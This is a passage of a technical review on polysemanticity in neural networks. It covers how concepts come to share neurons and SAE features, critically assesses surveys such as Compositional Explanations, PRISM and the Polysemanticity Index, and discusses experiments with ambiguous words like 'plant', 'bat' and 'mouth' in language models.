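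The network restored *Beatles* and the band members' surnames fairly well in real passages, accounting for more than half of the variation in each word, but it restored almost nothing when given one of these words alone. The surrounding words improved the result in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained *Beatles*. When similar passages didn't mention the band, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal. A word can evidently benefit from some interference while the network filters out the rest.

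The effect also varied between groups of words. As the number of dimensions increased, the months moved towards right angles to one another, while the Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement. Two groups of related words in the same network can therefore differ in how much their members overlap.

Relatedness here means appearing in the same passages, which differs slightly from having a related meaning. The spellings *colour* and *color* mean the same thing but rarely occur together, so their overlap would be negative if they behaved as in the two-feature example. In a narrow network they might still end up close, because both occur near words like *paint* and *red*. Co-occurrence is better evidence of associations like those behind metonymy than of similarity.

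A task can also make a network arrange concepts by how they are related, even when the data contain no correlations between them. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to work out the direction from one American city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities tended to occur together. The network still learned internal directions for the two coordinates of a map. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when the researchers kept only these directions, and to 22 per cent when they removed them. A neuron that tracked latitude would respond to many northern cities, which would be related because the task depends on their locations.

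SAE features may become polysemantic for a different statistical reason. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that this happens when two concepts are often present together, whether or not they are correlated. For example, two independent concepts that each appear in half of all inputs appear together in a quarter of them, far more often than two perfectly correlated concepts that appear in only 1 per cent of inputs. On this account, an SAE feature could combine two unrelated concepts because both are common.

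### Incidental and structural interference

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) makes the theoretical distinction closest to the one between homonymy and polysemy. It calls interference incidental if features share dimensions only because they rarely or never occur together. Its example is marine biology and abstract algebra, which a model can represent in the same dimensions because context makes clear which is present. (Lecomte and colleagues use "incidental" for a different cause, the random starting weights.) Interference is structural if features share dimensions because of how they are related. The days of the week, for example, might share a small space in which their directions form a circle, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

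Incidental interference corresponds to homonymy, and structural interference to polysemy. Ivanov and colleagues regard incidental interference as a compression trick that researchers would like to undo. But undoing structural interference can lose information. For example, separating the days of the week into seven independent features would discard their order.

They illustrate structural interference with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions perpendicular to that plane. The inner product is −0.5 between any two of rock, paper and scissors, −1 between heads and tails, and 0 between features from different groups. A standard SAE would return five separate directions without describing how they are grouped.

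Ivanov and colleagues recover the groups using the matrix *F* = *WW*ᵀ, where the columns of *W* are the features' directions. The eigenspaces of *F* are at right angles to each other, and *F* stretches all vectors within an eigenspace by the same factor. In this example, *F* stretches the plane of the hand signs by 1.5 and the line of the coin by 2. Features confined to different eigenspaces can't interfere with each other, so the method finds the two groups even after rotating the space or reordering the features.

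But the geometry doesn't determine whether the members of a group are related. If a network gave marine biology and abstract algebra opposite directions along a line of their own, their inner product would be −1 and the stretching factor would be 2, as for heads and tails. Both pairs consist of concepts that never occur together. Heads and tails are related because they are the two results of a coin toss, but the matrix doesn't contain that information. Finding it would require looking at the data or at what the network does with the features.

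The sign of the overlap doesn't show whether two concepts are related either, since related concepts can overlap positively, like *December* and *Christmas*, or negatively, like *rock* and *paper*. A more elaborate arrangement, like the circle of weekdays, is better evidence of a relationship, because unrelated concepts would be unlikely to fall into a meaningful order by chance.

### From directions to neurons

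Two concepts can share a neuron even when their directions don't overlap. In the 45-degree example, both neurons respond to both features although the overlap is 0. Two directions can also overlap considerably without any neuron responding strongly to both. An inner product of 0.4 could come from one neuron on which each direction has a weight of about 0.63, or from 4,000 neurons that contribute an average of 0.0001 each, in which case nobody inspecting a single neuron would notice the overlap.

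This limits what we can infer about neurons from the results on correlated words. The middle layer in Prieto's network has no nonlinear function, so one could rotate its activations without changing the output. The rotation would preserve the clusters of words but completely change which words each neuron responds to. The experiment therefore gives us reason to expect that related concepts will have similar directions, and perhaps that an SAE feature will respond to several of them, but not that they will share a neuron. The most direct evidence about neurons comes from the toy models in which a ReLU or a penalty favors aligning features with neurons.

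### Which cause matters most in large models

Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of their toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks. Shi and colleagues reported in September 2026 that nobody had measured the separate contributions of rotation, noise during training and a shortage of dimensions to polysemanticity in a trained model.

Widening a layer should affect each cause differently. Sharing due to a shortage of neurons should disappear once the layer has enough of them. Chance collisions should only halve each time the number of neurons doubles, and a rotation could persist at any width. But nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it is hard to tell when a layer has enough neurons. A wider model may also learn more features, in which case the shortage would remain.

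Some neurons that seem to be shared between concepts may instead respond to a word form like *bank*, whatever it means, and none of the four explanations would be needed for them. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that earlier studies of superposition and of how polysemanticity arises did not check for this.

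## What surveys of individual neurons have found

Toy models show how two concepts could come to share a neuron, but researchers have to examine trained networks to find out which concepts do. They have found many neurons that respond to several concepts. Few surveys measure whether those concepts are related, and the ones that do rely mostly on human judgement.

### The cat and car neuron

*Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describes the best-known example, a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Based on feature visualisation, AISafety.info calls this combination an accident. In feature visualisation, researchers generate an image and repeatedly adjust it to increase the neuron's activation. They can also generate several images for the same neuron and reward differences between them.

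The images for this neuron show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. If the neuron responded to something cats and cars have in common, such as a pair of round shapes that could be eyes or headlights, all the images should contain it.

These images are fairly good evidence against a shared visual property, but only because they lack a common element, which a person has to judge by eye. Their variety alone is not enough, because the procedure rewards variety and would also produce different images for a neuron that responds to all dogs. The images also show only what activates the neuron. Later layers might still use the activation for a purpose to which both cats and cars are relevant.

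Two of the three triggers are clearly related, since cat faces and cat legs belong to the same animal and often appear in the same photographs. Like the building and the team called *school*, they are connected but don't look alike. The third trigger is unrelated to either, so the neuron has one related pair of concepts and two accidental pairs.

We can't tell how common accidental sharing is from a single neuron or from a count of the patterns that activate each neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a study by Geva and colleagues that found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model, but those patterns could be closely related, like the senses of *mouth*, or unrelated, like those of *bat*.

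### Judging combinations by eye

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) asked whether neurons learn meaningful combinations of concepts or respond to unrelated ones. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. They used photographs in which people had labelled regions with any of 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts and colours.

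"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" (Mu and Andreas, 2020) identified the image regions with the top 0.5 per cent of each neuron's activations, then searched for a logical formula that picked out the same regions, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". It scored each match by dividing the area shared by the neuron's regions and the formula's regions by the total area that either covers. The average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. If the two sets of regions are equal in size, a score of 0.099 means that only about 18 per cent of each overlaps the other, so even long formulas leave most of a neuron's activity unexplained.

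Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and their formulas. They judged that 40 of the neurons (31 per cent) responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 seemed meaningful:

| What the neuron combines | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with related names | 50 | kinds of tower |
| Concepts that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | cradles, buses and fire escapes, which all have vertical rails |
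| One concept minus part of another | 10 | water that isn't blue |

Somebody who read only the names of the concepts would probably have called 68 of the 128 neurons (53 per cent) unrelated mixtures. Looking at the images reduced that share to 31 per cent.

In this survey, Mu and Andreas do try to separate neurons that respond to related concepts from those whose concepts share a neuron by accident. A neuron for the mouths of rivers and faces would count as meaningful if they noticed that both are openings, while a neuron for the two kinds of *bat* would count as polysemantic. But they made these judgments themselves and mostly looked for resemblance, which can miss relations like those behind metonymy. For example, they list a neuron for columns and chandeliers as polysemantic. Its formula includes courthouses, throne rooms and ballrooms, so the two concepts may be related because both are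 found in grand buildings.

In other cases, it is unclear whether the things a neuron responds to are related. Mu and Andreas also count a neuron for bookcases and fire stations as polysemantic. Its formula includes garage doors, whose panels form rows much as shelves do. This similarity might be why the neuron responds to both bookcases and fire stations, but people find such similarities easily, so it might also be a coincidence.

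### Weaker activations

The figure of 31 per cent applies only to the strongest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, repeated the inspection across the full range of activations. They divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five bands by strength, found a formula of three concepts for each band, and inspected 128 neurons by hand. About 85 per cent were polysemantic, while about 15 per cent responded to related concepts in every band.

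One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation. Another responded to streets at every level, but in more specific settings as its activation rose. Examining only the highest range of activations could therefore miss an unrelated concept in one neuron and a broader version of the same concept in another.

The 85 per cent figure may be too high, however. In the weakest band, 93 per cent of the formulas were of a kind that the method also produces for untrained networks, such as "black OR blue OR grey", as were 37 per cent in the next band. If La Rosa and colleagues counted a mismatch with one of these formulas as an unrelated concept, they would have classified some neurons as polysemantic because of noise. They describe their judgements as subjective and the percentages as only an indication.

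Even so, weak activations can matter. In preliminary experiments, La Rosa and colleagues found that the network used several bands to make its decisions. The share of polysemantic neurons in this layer could plausibly be anywhere between the two figures.

### Several descriptions for each unit

Researchers who study language models usually can't rely on texts with every concept marked, so they often show a second language model some texts that strongly activate a neuron and ask it for a description. A single description can easily leave out a less common concept, so Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues produce five descriptions for each neuron in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025).

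The PRISM method starts with 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a unit's activations. A separate model converts each excerpt into a vector that represents its content, and an algorithm divides the vectors into five clusters. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes what the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each cluster have in common. Word sense induction groups a word's contexts in much the same way.

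The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between vectors for a unit's five descriptions, so a lower score means a more polysemantic unit. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities, personal experiences, and the use of "a" or "an" before a noun.

Kopf and colleagues also had seven people label the clusters for eight units and rate, from 0 to 1, how well each unit's labels fitted together. These ratings agreed well overall with PRISM's scores, although eight units is a small sample. For example, one neuron received 0.40 from people and 0.38 from PRISM, and an SAE feature whose descriptions were all about time received high scores from both.

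This agreement suggests that PRISM measures how varied a unit's descriptions are, but related concepts can also have very different descriptions. For a neuron that responds to both senses of *mouth*, the descriptions might be "places where rivers meet the sea" and "lips and facial expressions". The cosine similarity of these descriptions could be as low as that of descriptions of flying mammals and sports equipment. Kopf and colleagues compared the scores with those of randomly chosen descriptions, but not with those of concepts known to be related or unrelated.

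The score is also informative only if the descriptions are accurate. To test this, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts for each description and compared the unit's activations on them with its activations on 1,000 other texts. They report the probability that a text written to fit the description activates the unit more strongly than one of the others, where 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the averages for about 60 units from each model:

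| Units | Best of five descriptions | Average of five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Picking the best of five descriptions raises the score even if the descriptions are wrong. An earlier version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports that when GPT-2 XL neurons were given five descriptions taken at random from other neurons, the best description scored 0.65 and the average was 0.52. The average description of a Llama neuron therefore scored no better than a random description of a GPT-2 XL neuron.

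The descriptions of each Llama neuron were also often nearly as different from one another as random descriptions. This could mean that Llama's neurons are highly polysemantic, but if most of the descriptions are wrong, their variety is poor evidence of what the neurons respond to.

### The Polysemanticity Index

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) gives each neuron in part of the image classifier ResNet-50 a single score. Gupta and Kumar use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to convert the 50 image patches that most activate a neuron into vectors. They then divide the patches into two to five clusters and calculate three quantities.

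The first, *S*, measures how well separated the clusters are. For each patch, it compares the average distance *a* to the rest of its own cluster with the average distance *b* to the nearest other cluster:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

A patch with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6 scores 0.67, and *S* is the average score over all patches. *Q* measures how closely the clusters match the labels of the original images, such as the name of an animal. *D* measures how clearly each cluster matches one text label. It is the difference between a cluster's similarity to the best-matching of 1,602 text prompts and its similarity to the second best, averaged over the clusters.

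Each quantity can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar calibrate it against randomised data. They subtract the average for the randomised data, divide by the standard deviation, and convert the result *z* into a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The index is the product of the three calibrated values:

PSI = *Ŝ* × *Q̂* × *D̂*.

A neuron at chance level on all three components has an index of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. A neuron two standard deviations above chance on all three has an index of about 0.68. The index separated real neurons from randomised data almost perfectly, and it was higher in the last stage of the network than in the stage before it.

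However, the calibration of *S* has a serious problem. Gupta and Kumar randomise the patches by rotating all their vectors together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. Since *S* depends only on distances, the rotated patches should score the same as the originals, apart from any randomness in the clustering. The rotated patches therefore can't show what *S* would be without clusters, which makes it hard to interpret the reported result that *S* alone perfectly separates the last stage from randomised data.

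The rankings were also unstable. A ranking based on 40 patches per neuron instead of 50 correlated at only 0.42 with the original. Values of *D* computed with a different model for interpreting the text prompts correlated at only about 0.21 with the original values.

Even with better calibration, the index wouldn't distinguish related from accidental sharing. *Q* would be lower for a neuron that responds to cat faces and cat legs, which usually come from images with the same label, than for one that responds to cats and cars. But two breeds of dog can have separate labels, so a neuron that responds to both could also score well on *Q*. *D* doesn't compare the clusters with each other, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would score well. A high index is evidence that a neuron's clusters are separate and easy to name, which could be true whether they are related, like the senses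 of *mouth*, or unrelated, like the senses of *bat*.

For ten neurons with high scores, Gupta and Kumar also replaced the most strongly activating patch in an image with other patches. A patch from the same cluster increased activation by 0.15 on average, while one from a different cluster of the same neuron reduced it. This suggests that the clusters reflect a real difference in how the neuron responds. But patches from both clusters activate the neuron strongly in their original images, so part of the effect may come from how well a patch fits its new surroundings.

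### Clustering by what the neuron reads

PRISM and the Polysemanticity Index use an outside model to decide which inputs are alike. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, uses the neuron's own weights instead. Foote keeps the weighted inputs separate, as they are before the neuron adds them up:

*e* = *h* ⊙ *w*,

where *h* is the list of numbers that the neuron receives, *w* is its list of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number.

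Suppose a neuron has the weights (1, 1, 0). The inputs (1, 0, 5), (1, 0, −5) and (0, 1, 5) all add up to 1 after weighting, so the activation is the same for each. The neuron embeddings are (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The first two are identical because their inputs differ only in the third number, which has a weight of 0. The last is at right angles to them because its activation comes from the second number instead of the first.

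This makes the method better than comparing descriptions for testing whether the things a neuron responds to are related. If a neuron responded to both kinds of *mouth* because of something they share, such as the idea of an opening, their embeddings should partly overlap, while those for the two kinds of *bat* should overlap little.

Foote applied the method to GPT-2 Small. For each neuron, he used up to 100 examples that reached at least 75 per cent of its highest known activation. An algorithm repeatedly merged the closest clusters and stopped when the distance between them, measured as 1 minus cosine similarity, exceeded 0.5. The typical distance was 0.21 within clusters and 0.73 between them. Without the neuron's weights, the figures were 0.31 and 0.63, so the weights made the clusters more distinct.

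The order of merging gives some information about relatedness. For one neuron, the examples formed six clusters, two of which, both about numbers of events, were close together. Foote reports that neurons with several related but distinct behaviours are quite common in GPT-2 Small. This is some of the most direct evidence that language models have related sharing, but Foote formed this impression by looking through the results and did not count such neurons.

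Foote also found a neuron that showed its main behaviour almost 50 times as often as a second one. Someone who read only a few examples would probably have missed the second.

The distances have a technical weakness because they depend on the coordinates the model uses to store information. If we rotate the first two numbers in the toy example by 45 degrees, and rotate the weights to match, the weights become about (1.41, 0, 0). All three inputs then have the embedding (1, 0, 0), so two concepts that seemed entirely unrelated now look identical, although the neuron's activations haven't changed. Foote's clusters often make sense to a reader, so the coordinates in GPT-2 Small may not be arbitrary, but we would need to compare the distances with known cases before using them to measure relatedness.

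### Searching for themes and working from lists

When a language model writes the labels, its instructions can affect whether concepts look related. PRISM prompts Gemini to describe the common pattern in a set of texts and to "try to find overarching concepts". A model given this instruction will tend to supply a theme even if there isn't one. When Kopf and colleagues filled the clusters with random sentences, Gemini still wrote descriptions, and the best of five scored 0.68, compared with 0.85 for the real clusters. If a cluster contains two unrelated concepts, a vague description could make them look like a single concept.

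The opposite can happen between clusters. Gemini describes each cluster separately, so its descriptions can miss what all five have in common. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), an earlier method had described one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B as responding to brand names, such as "RealEstate" and "homedepot". *NeuronScope* adds names written in the style of computer code, in which programmers join words together. The neuron may simply respond to words written without a space between them, even though brands and code look like two concepts.

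Surveys that use a fixed list of concepts have a different problem, because they can find only what is on the list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* that such surveys can't reveal unexpected behaviour. Mu and Andreas had no label for vertical rails, so their search described one neuron as "cradle OR bus OR fire escape", and only the images showed the connection. An automated survey that stopped at the formula would have recorded three unrelated concepts.

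A list can also make closely related inputs count as different concepts. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, call a neuron polysemantic if it is among the 30 per cent most strongly active for more than one class in a dataset. In a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, more than 60 per cent of the neurons in this top group for one class were also in it for the other. Two independent selections would share about 30 per cent, so chance alone does not explain the overlap. But a neuron that responds to discussion of films would be active for both classes.

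Haider and colleagues also found that different classes often activate the same neuron to different degrees. For example, a Llama neuron associated mainly with technology news was more active for stories that also involved business and less active for ones that touched on sport. A gradual change like this could reflect a relationship between the topics, such as how commercial a story is, but two unrelated concepts could also activate a neuron at different strengths by chance.

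### The same pair in different networks

Recurrence across separately trained networks would be the counterpart of recurrence across languages, but there is little evidence on it so far.

Williams, in *Exploring Polysemantic Universality with Embeddings*, looked for such combinations in five sets of word vectors. For each dimension, Williams found the words whose vectors were closest to a vector that was zero in every other dimension, then compared the lists across models. Models trained on different texts shared at most two of these words, while three models trained on the same collection of texts shared between 56 and 70. Williams found no evidence of universal combinations and concluded that the combinations depend heavily on the training data.

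This small project is weak evidence either way. It counted words that appeared anywhere in both models' lists, without checking whether the same two words shared a dimension in both models. There is also little reason to expect the individual dimensions of separately trained models to match, since the rotation of the vectors is arbitrary. Two models could combine the same concepts in directions that this comparison would miss.

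Mu and Andreas give two examples from image classifiers. One neuron in ResNet-18 that helped identify clean rooms also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's classification changed to "clean room". Other networks trained on the same photographs didn't make this mistake, so the combination seems peculiar to one network, even though igloos and clean rooms are both often white. By contrast, making the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue led several networks to classify the picture as a grotto. Mu and Andreas attribute this shared mistake to a bias in the training photographs.

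Gong, Lai and Song reported in 2025 that some pairs of interfering concepts recur in several language models. This suggests that random starting weights don't fully explain the pairings, but networks trained on similar text are no more independent of one another than closely related languages are.

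## Experiments with ambiguous words inside language models

Surveys of neurons usually depend on someone's judgement about whether a neuron's triggers are related. Experiments with ambiguous words offer more control, because people have already labelled many sentences with the sense of each word. Researchers can change a word's meaning while keeping the word the same, or the reverse. They have found that some neurons and SAE features respond to a word whatever it means. They know much less about whether related senses share neurons more often than unrelated ones, because most experiments mix polysemous words with homonyms.

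### Same word or same meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa compare neuron activations for pairs of sentences in four conditions. With *plant* as the example, the pairs might be:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | a car *plant* and a steel *plant* | a car *plant* and a house *plant* |
| Different word | a car *plant* and a car *factory* | a house *plant* and a *trumpet* |

If a neuron responds to the idea of a factory, its activation should be similar for *factory* and for *plant* used in that sense. If it responds to the word *plant*, its activation should be similar for car plants and house plants.

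The sentences come from SemCor, a collection of English texts tagged with WordNet senses. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 words (156 nouns and 251 verbs), each with two senses and about ten sentences per sense. They tested nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of a layer's neurons at the last token of the ambiguous word. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the activations for the two sentences in each pair.

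They summarise the results with a lexical contribution ratio:

*R* = (*W* − *M*) / (*B* − *N*),

where *W* is the average similarity when the sentences share only the word, *M* when they share only the meaning, *B* when they share both and *N* when they share neither. If *R* is 0, the word and the meaning contribute equally, and if it is positive, the word contributes more. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, *W* was 0.117 and *M* was 0.076 on average across layers. The difference is 0.041 and the ratio was 0.45, so the full range from *N* to *B* must be about 0.09.

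The ratio was above zero at every layer of all nine models. It generally fell with depth. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Two other ways of comparing the activations put the four conditions in the same order. In a smaller test with 20 nouns from Wikipedia, GPT-2's ratio was higher, falling from 0.98 to 0.57.

### What else could raise the ratio

The ratio measures the effect of the word form only if the two senses have nothing else in common. This is true of *bat*, but the senses of *mouth* also share part of their meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa pool homonyms and polysemous words, so when a neuron responds to the meaning that two related senses share, they count the resulting similarity as an effect of the word form.

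They reduced this problem by choosing senses that are far apart in WordNet, which arranges senses in a tree of categories. Their measure, Wu–Palmer similarity, is twice the depth of the narrowest category that contains both senses, divided by the sum of the two senses' depths. Its maximum is 1. They set an upper limit of 0.5, and the chosen pairs averaged 0.16.

However, two senses with a low score can still be related. The building and the institution called *school* are closely connected, but one is a physical object and the other is a group of people, so they are far apart in the tree. Ait Hou and Hwa also report that the order of the conditions stayed the same with any limit from 0.35 to 0.65. But no pair scored above 0.22, so even a limit of 0.35 wouldn't exclude any of them. The study provides little evidence about closely related senses.

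The comparison with synonyms has weaknesses too. Only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym in SemCor, and synonyms seldom mean exactly the same thing or fit the same sentences. These differences make *M* lower than it would be for two words with identical meanings, which raises the ratio.

The model may also lack the context needed to identify the correct sense. Seven of the nine models process text from left to right. In a sentence that starts "The plant closed after a strike", such a model computes the activations for *plant* using only "The" as context, so its neurons can't distinguish the senses yet. The other two models, BERT and ELECTRA, use the text on both sides. Their lowest ratios were 0.21 and 0.25, compared with 0.29 for GPT-2, which is similar in size. Missing context therefore seems to explain part of the result, but not all.

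Finally, word form has an advantage from the start, because a token's initial vector is the same for every sense. Apart from differences such as plural endings, two uses of *plant* therefore have a similarity of 1 at this stage, whatever their meanings. If synonyms had a similarity of 0.4 and unrelated words 0.2, the ratio would be (1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.75. The actual ratios for the initial vectors ranged from 0.71 to 0.89.

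The neurons' ratios exceed those of the initial vectors only in the first layer of the left-to-right models, but Ait Hou and Hwa take the higher ratios as evidence that the neurons amplify this effect. GPT-2's ratio rises from 0.71 to 0.74 in the first layer, then falls to 0.63 in the second and stays lower. BERT's falls from 0.78 to 0.66 in the first layer. The simplest explanation is that models start with the word form and gradually add information about its sense from the context.

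Ait Hou and Hwa accept that neurons active for every sense of a word probably represent the word before the model disambiguates it. Their main claim is that these neurons are not evidence of superposition, because they respond to one word instead of storing two concepts. That claim is reasonable even if the ratio exaggerates the effect.

### Form detectors

To study individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa calculate a sense selectivity index for each neuron and word:

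SSI = |*μ*_A − *μ*_B| / *σ*,

where *μ*_A and *μ*_B are the neuron's average activations for the two senses and *σ* is its typical variation within a sense. If a neuron averages 3 for car plants and 1 for house plants, with a variation of 0.8, its index is 2.5. They call a neuron sense-selective if its index is above 2. A neuron is sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and it is more active than the median neuron. In the four smaller models for which they give figures by layer, fewer than 1 per cent of neurons were sense-selective.

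These classifications are rough because they rest on about ten sentences per sense. If a neuron's true index were 0.8, which statisticians conventionally consider a large difference, its measured index would fall below 0.5 about a quarter of the time. For the words with only five sentences per sense, chance alone could put about 1 per cent of neurons above 2.

Ait Hou and Hwa also searched, without using the sense labels, for neurons that respond to a word regardless of its meaning. For each word, they ranked neurons by how steady their activation was across sentences with that word, and by how much it differed from their activation for other words. They call the highest-ranking neurons form detectors. In GPT-2, 67 per cent of form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1 per cent were sense-selective. The ranking makes this result more likely, because a neuron that is more active for one sense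 has a less steady activation. The form detectors could also include neurons that respond to something two related senses share. Even so, some of them probably respond to a word regardless of its meaning.

Polysemy and homonymy describe how a word's senses are related, so neither term applies to a form detector, which responds to the word whatever its sense. A form detector for *bat* could seem to represent two unrelated concepts, the animal and the sports equipment, and one for *mouth* could seem to represent two related concepts, the mouth of a face and the mouth of a river, even though both neurons only detect a word's form. Researchers therefore need to rule out form detectors before they classify a neuron's concepts as related or unrelated.

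To test whether sense-selective neurons affect the model's predictions, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of about 142 neurons at a time with their average values. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. These are the results for 53 words in GPT-2, where A and B are a word's two senses:

| Neurons replaced | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
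|---|---|---|
| Selective for A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing the neurons selective for B clearly made predictions worse for sense B and hardly affected sense A. The evidence for the neurons selective for A is weaker, because replacing random neurons changed the perplexity for sense A more than replacing the selective ones did, though in the opposite direction. Ait Hou and Hwa report that sense-selective neurons were 6.6 times as specific as sense-blind ones, where specificity is the gap between the changes for the two senses. The 6.6 is an average of about 10 for B and less than 3 for A.

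Sense-blind neurons may together also contain information about a word's sense. In one test, a classifier that used only their activations identified the correct sense 42 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In another, with 20 nouns from Wikipedia, such a classifier was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for sense-selective neurons and 88 per cent for all neurons. Some of the 84 per cent could come from choosing each word's most common sense, but the classifier could also be combining small differences across many neurons.

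It is unclear how much of the polysemanticity in a model comes from form detectors. Ait Hou and Hwa propose a correction that lowers a neuron's polysemanticity score if it is a form detector. In GPT-2, the correction reclassified 6.5 per cent of the neurons labelled polysemantic in layer 6, and 10.4 per cent on average across layers. Ait Hou and Hwa consider these figures a lower bound because they counted only the top 50 form detectors for each word. But the results don't support their statement that the neurons labelled polysemantic are mostly detectors of word identity, since about nine in ten keep the label after the correction.

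The study also reports that 57 per cent of the pairs of inputs that activated these neurons shared a word form. But every input contained an ambiguous word, so the share should be lower in ordinary text.

In a further experiment, Ait Hou and Hwa looked for directions that separate words from their synonyms. Removing 20 of these directions from the activations reduced the lexical contribution ratio by 37 per cent in GPT-2 and 51 per cent in a larger model, Pythia-1B. Removing 50 made it negative. This would mean the effect of the word form is concentrated in a small part of the activations. But the detailed figures are inconsistent with these reductions, because they show same-word pairs becoming more similar and synonyms less similar, which would increase the ratio's numerator.

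### SAE features that respond to both senses

SAEs don't necessarily separate the senses of a word either. For each word, Ait Hou and Hwa identified the SAE features that were active in more than 30 per cent of the sentences for at least one sense. Between 18 and 36 per cent of these features, depending on the layer and the model, responded about equally to both senses. An SAE with four times as many features gave similar results, so making an SAE larger may not solve the problem.

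Many of these features may not be form detectors, since a feature could respond equally to car plants and house plants because both are nouns. Grammar and word form are also hard to separate. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports that SAE features associated with parts of speech also respond to spelling and to different forms of the same word.

Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is feature 5132 in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. It responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including *foot*, *church* and *kick*, and they conclude that it represents word form. But a detector for the word *foot* should be inactive for *church*, and this feature was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, so it barely distinguishes one word from another.

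*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) suggests another explanation. It examines features in Gemma 2 2B that are active for a large share of tokens, and finds that some in the early layers respond mostly to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Feature 5132 might also respond to these kinds of words, since all the words in Ait Hou and Hwa's study are nouns or verbs. This is a guess, because the feature is from a different model and a later layer.

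Some sparse autoencoder (SAE) features respond to just one word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked at the 20 tokens that most activated each feature. They counted a feature as responding to a single word if at least 60 per cent of these tokens were forms of the same word and the second-highest activation was at least 30 per cent below the highest. They also required the token to be a whole word. In GPT-2 Small, 364 of about 295,000 features met all three conditions, and 91 per cent of these were in the first layer. Without the whole-word condition, the total was 4,227.

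These features affect what the model predicts. Cho and colleagues removed them layer by layer in several models, and in 178 of 208 cases this significantly lowered the model's score for the corresponding word. A feature can respond to a single word and still distinguish its senses, for example by responding to *plant* only when it means a factory, so there could be fewer than 364 true form detectors. There could also be more, if the conditions are too strict. The count also depends on the SAE. The same method found almost no such features in SAEs for two models based on Llama, partly because the way those SAEs had been converted changed their activations.

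A low overall count is compatible with Ait Hou and Hwa's 18 to 36 per cent, because they count only the features active for a given word. A few features that respond to nearly every word could make up much of that share.

When an SAE feature blends two senses, the language model may still separate them. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an ordinary SAE on activations from Gemma 2 9B and found a feature that responded to *cookies* both in recipes and on websites. Levinson then trained another SAE alongside a smaller one, which was trained to rebuild each of the main SAE's directions from a few shared parts. The main SAE was penalized more when the smaller one rebuilt its directions well, which encouraged it to learn directions that weren't just combinations of others. The resulting SAE had one feature for baking and two for web technology.

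Both SAEs learned from activations of the same model, so the difference between the senses must have been present there. The same change in training separated two uses of *too* in GPT-2 Large, as in "too hot" and "me too". These are selected examples, and the overall improvement was modest. On a test of how well short descriptions matched the features' behaviour, scored from −1 to 1, the new GPT-2 SAE averaged 0.248 and the ordinary one 0.230.

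Groups of features can also separate senses that individual features blend. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) measures how much each feature contributes to a model's score for an ambiguous word. For each sense, it selects the eight features whose contributions differ most from those for the other senses. These groups identified the sense in new contexts with 80 to 92 per cent accuracy, depending on the model.

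### Comparing the strongest feature in two sentences

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a benchmark for this question. It contains 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half its meaning differs. For example, *space* has the same meaning in a sentence about an open space in the jungle and one about a space between someone's teeth, but a different meaning in one about astronauts.

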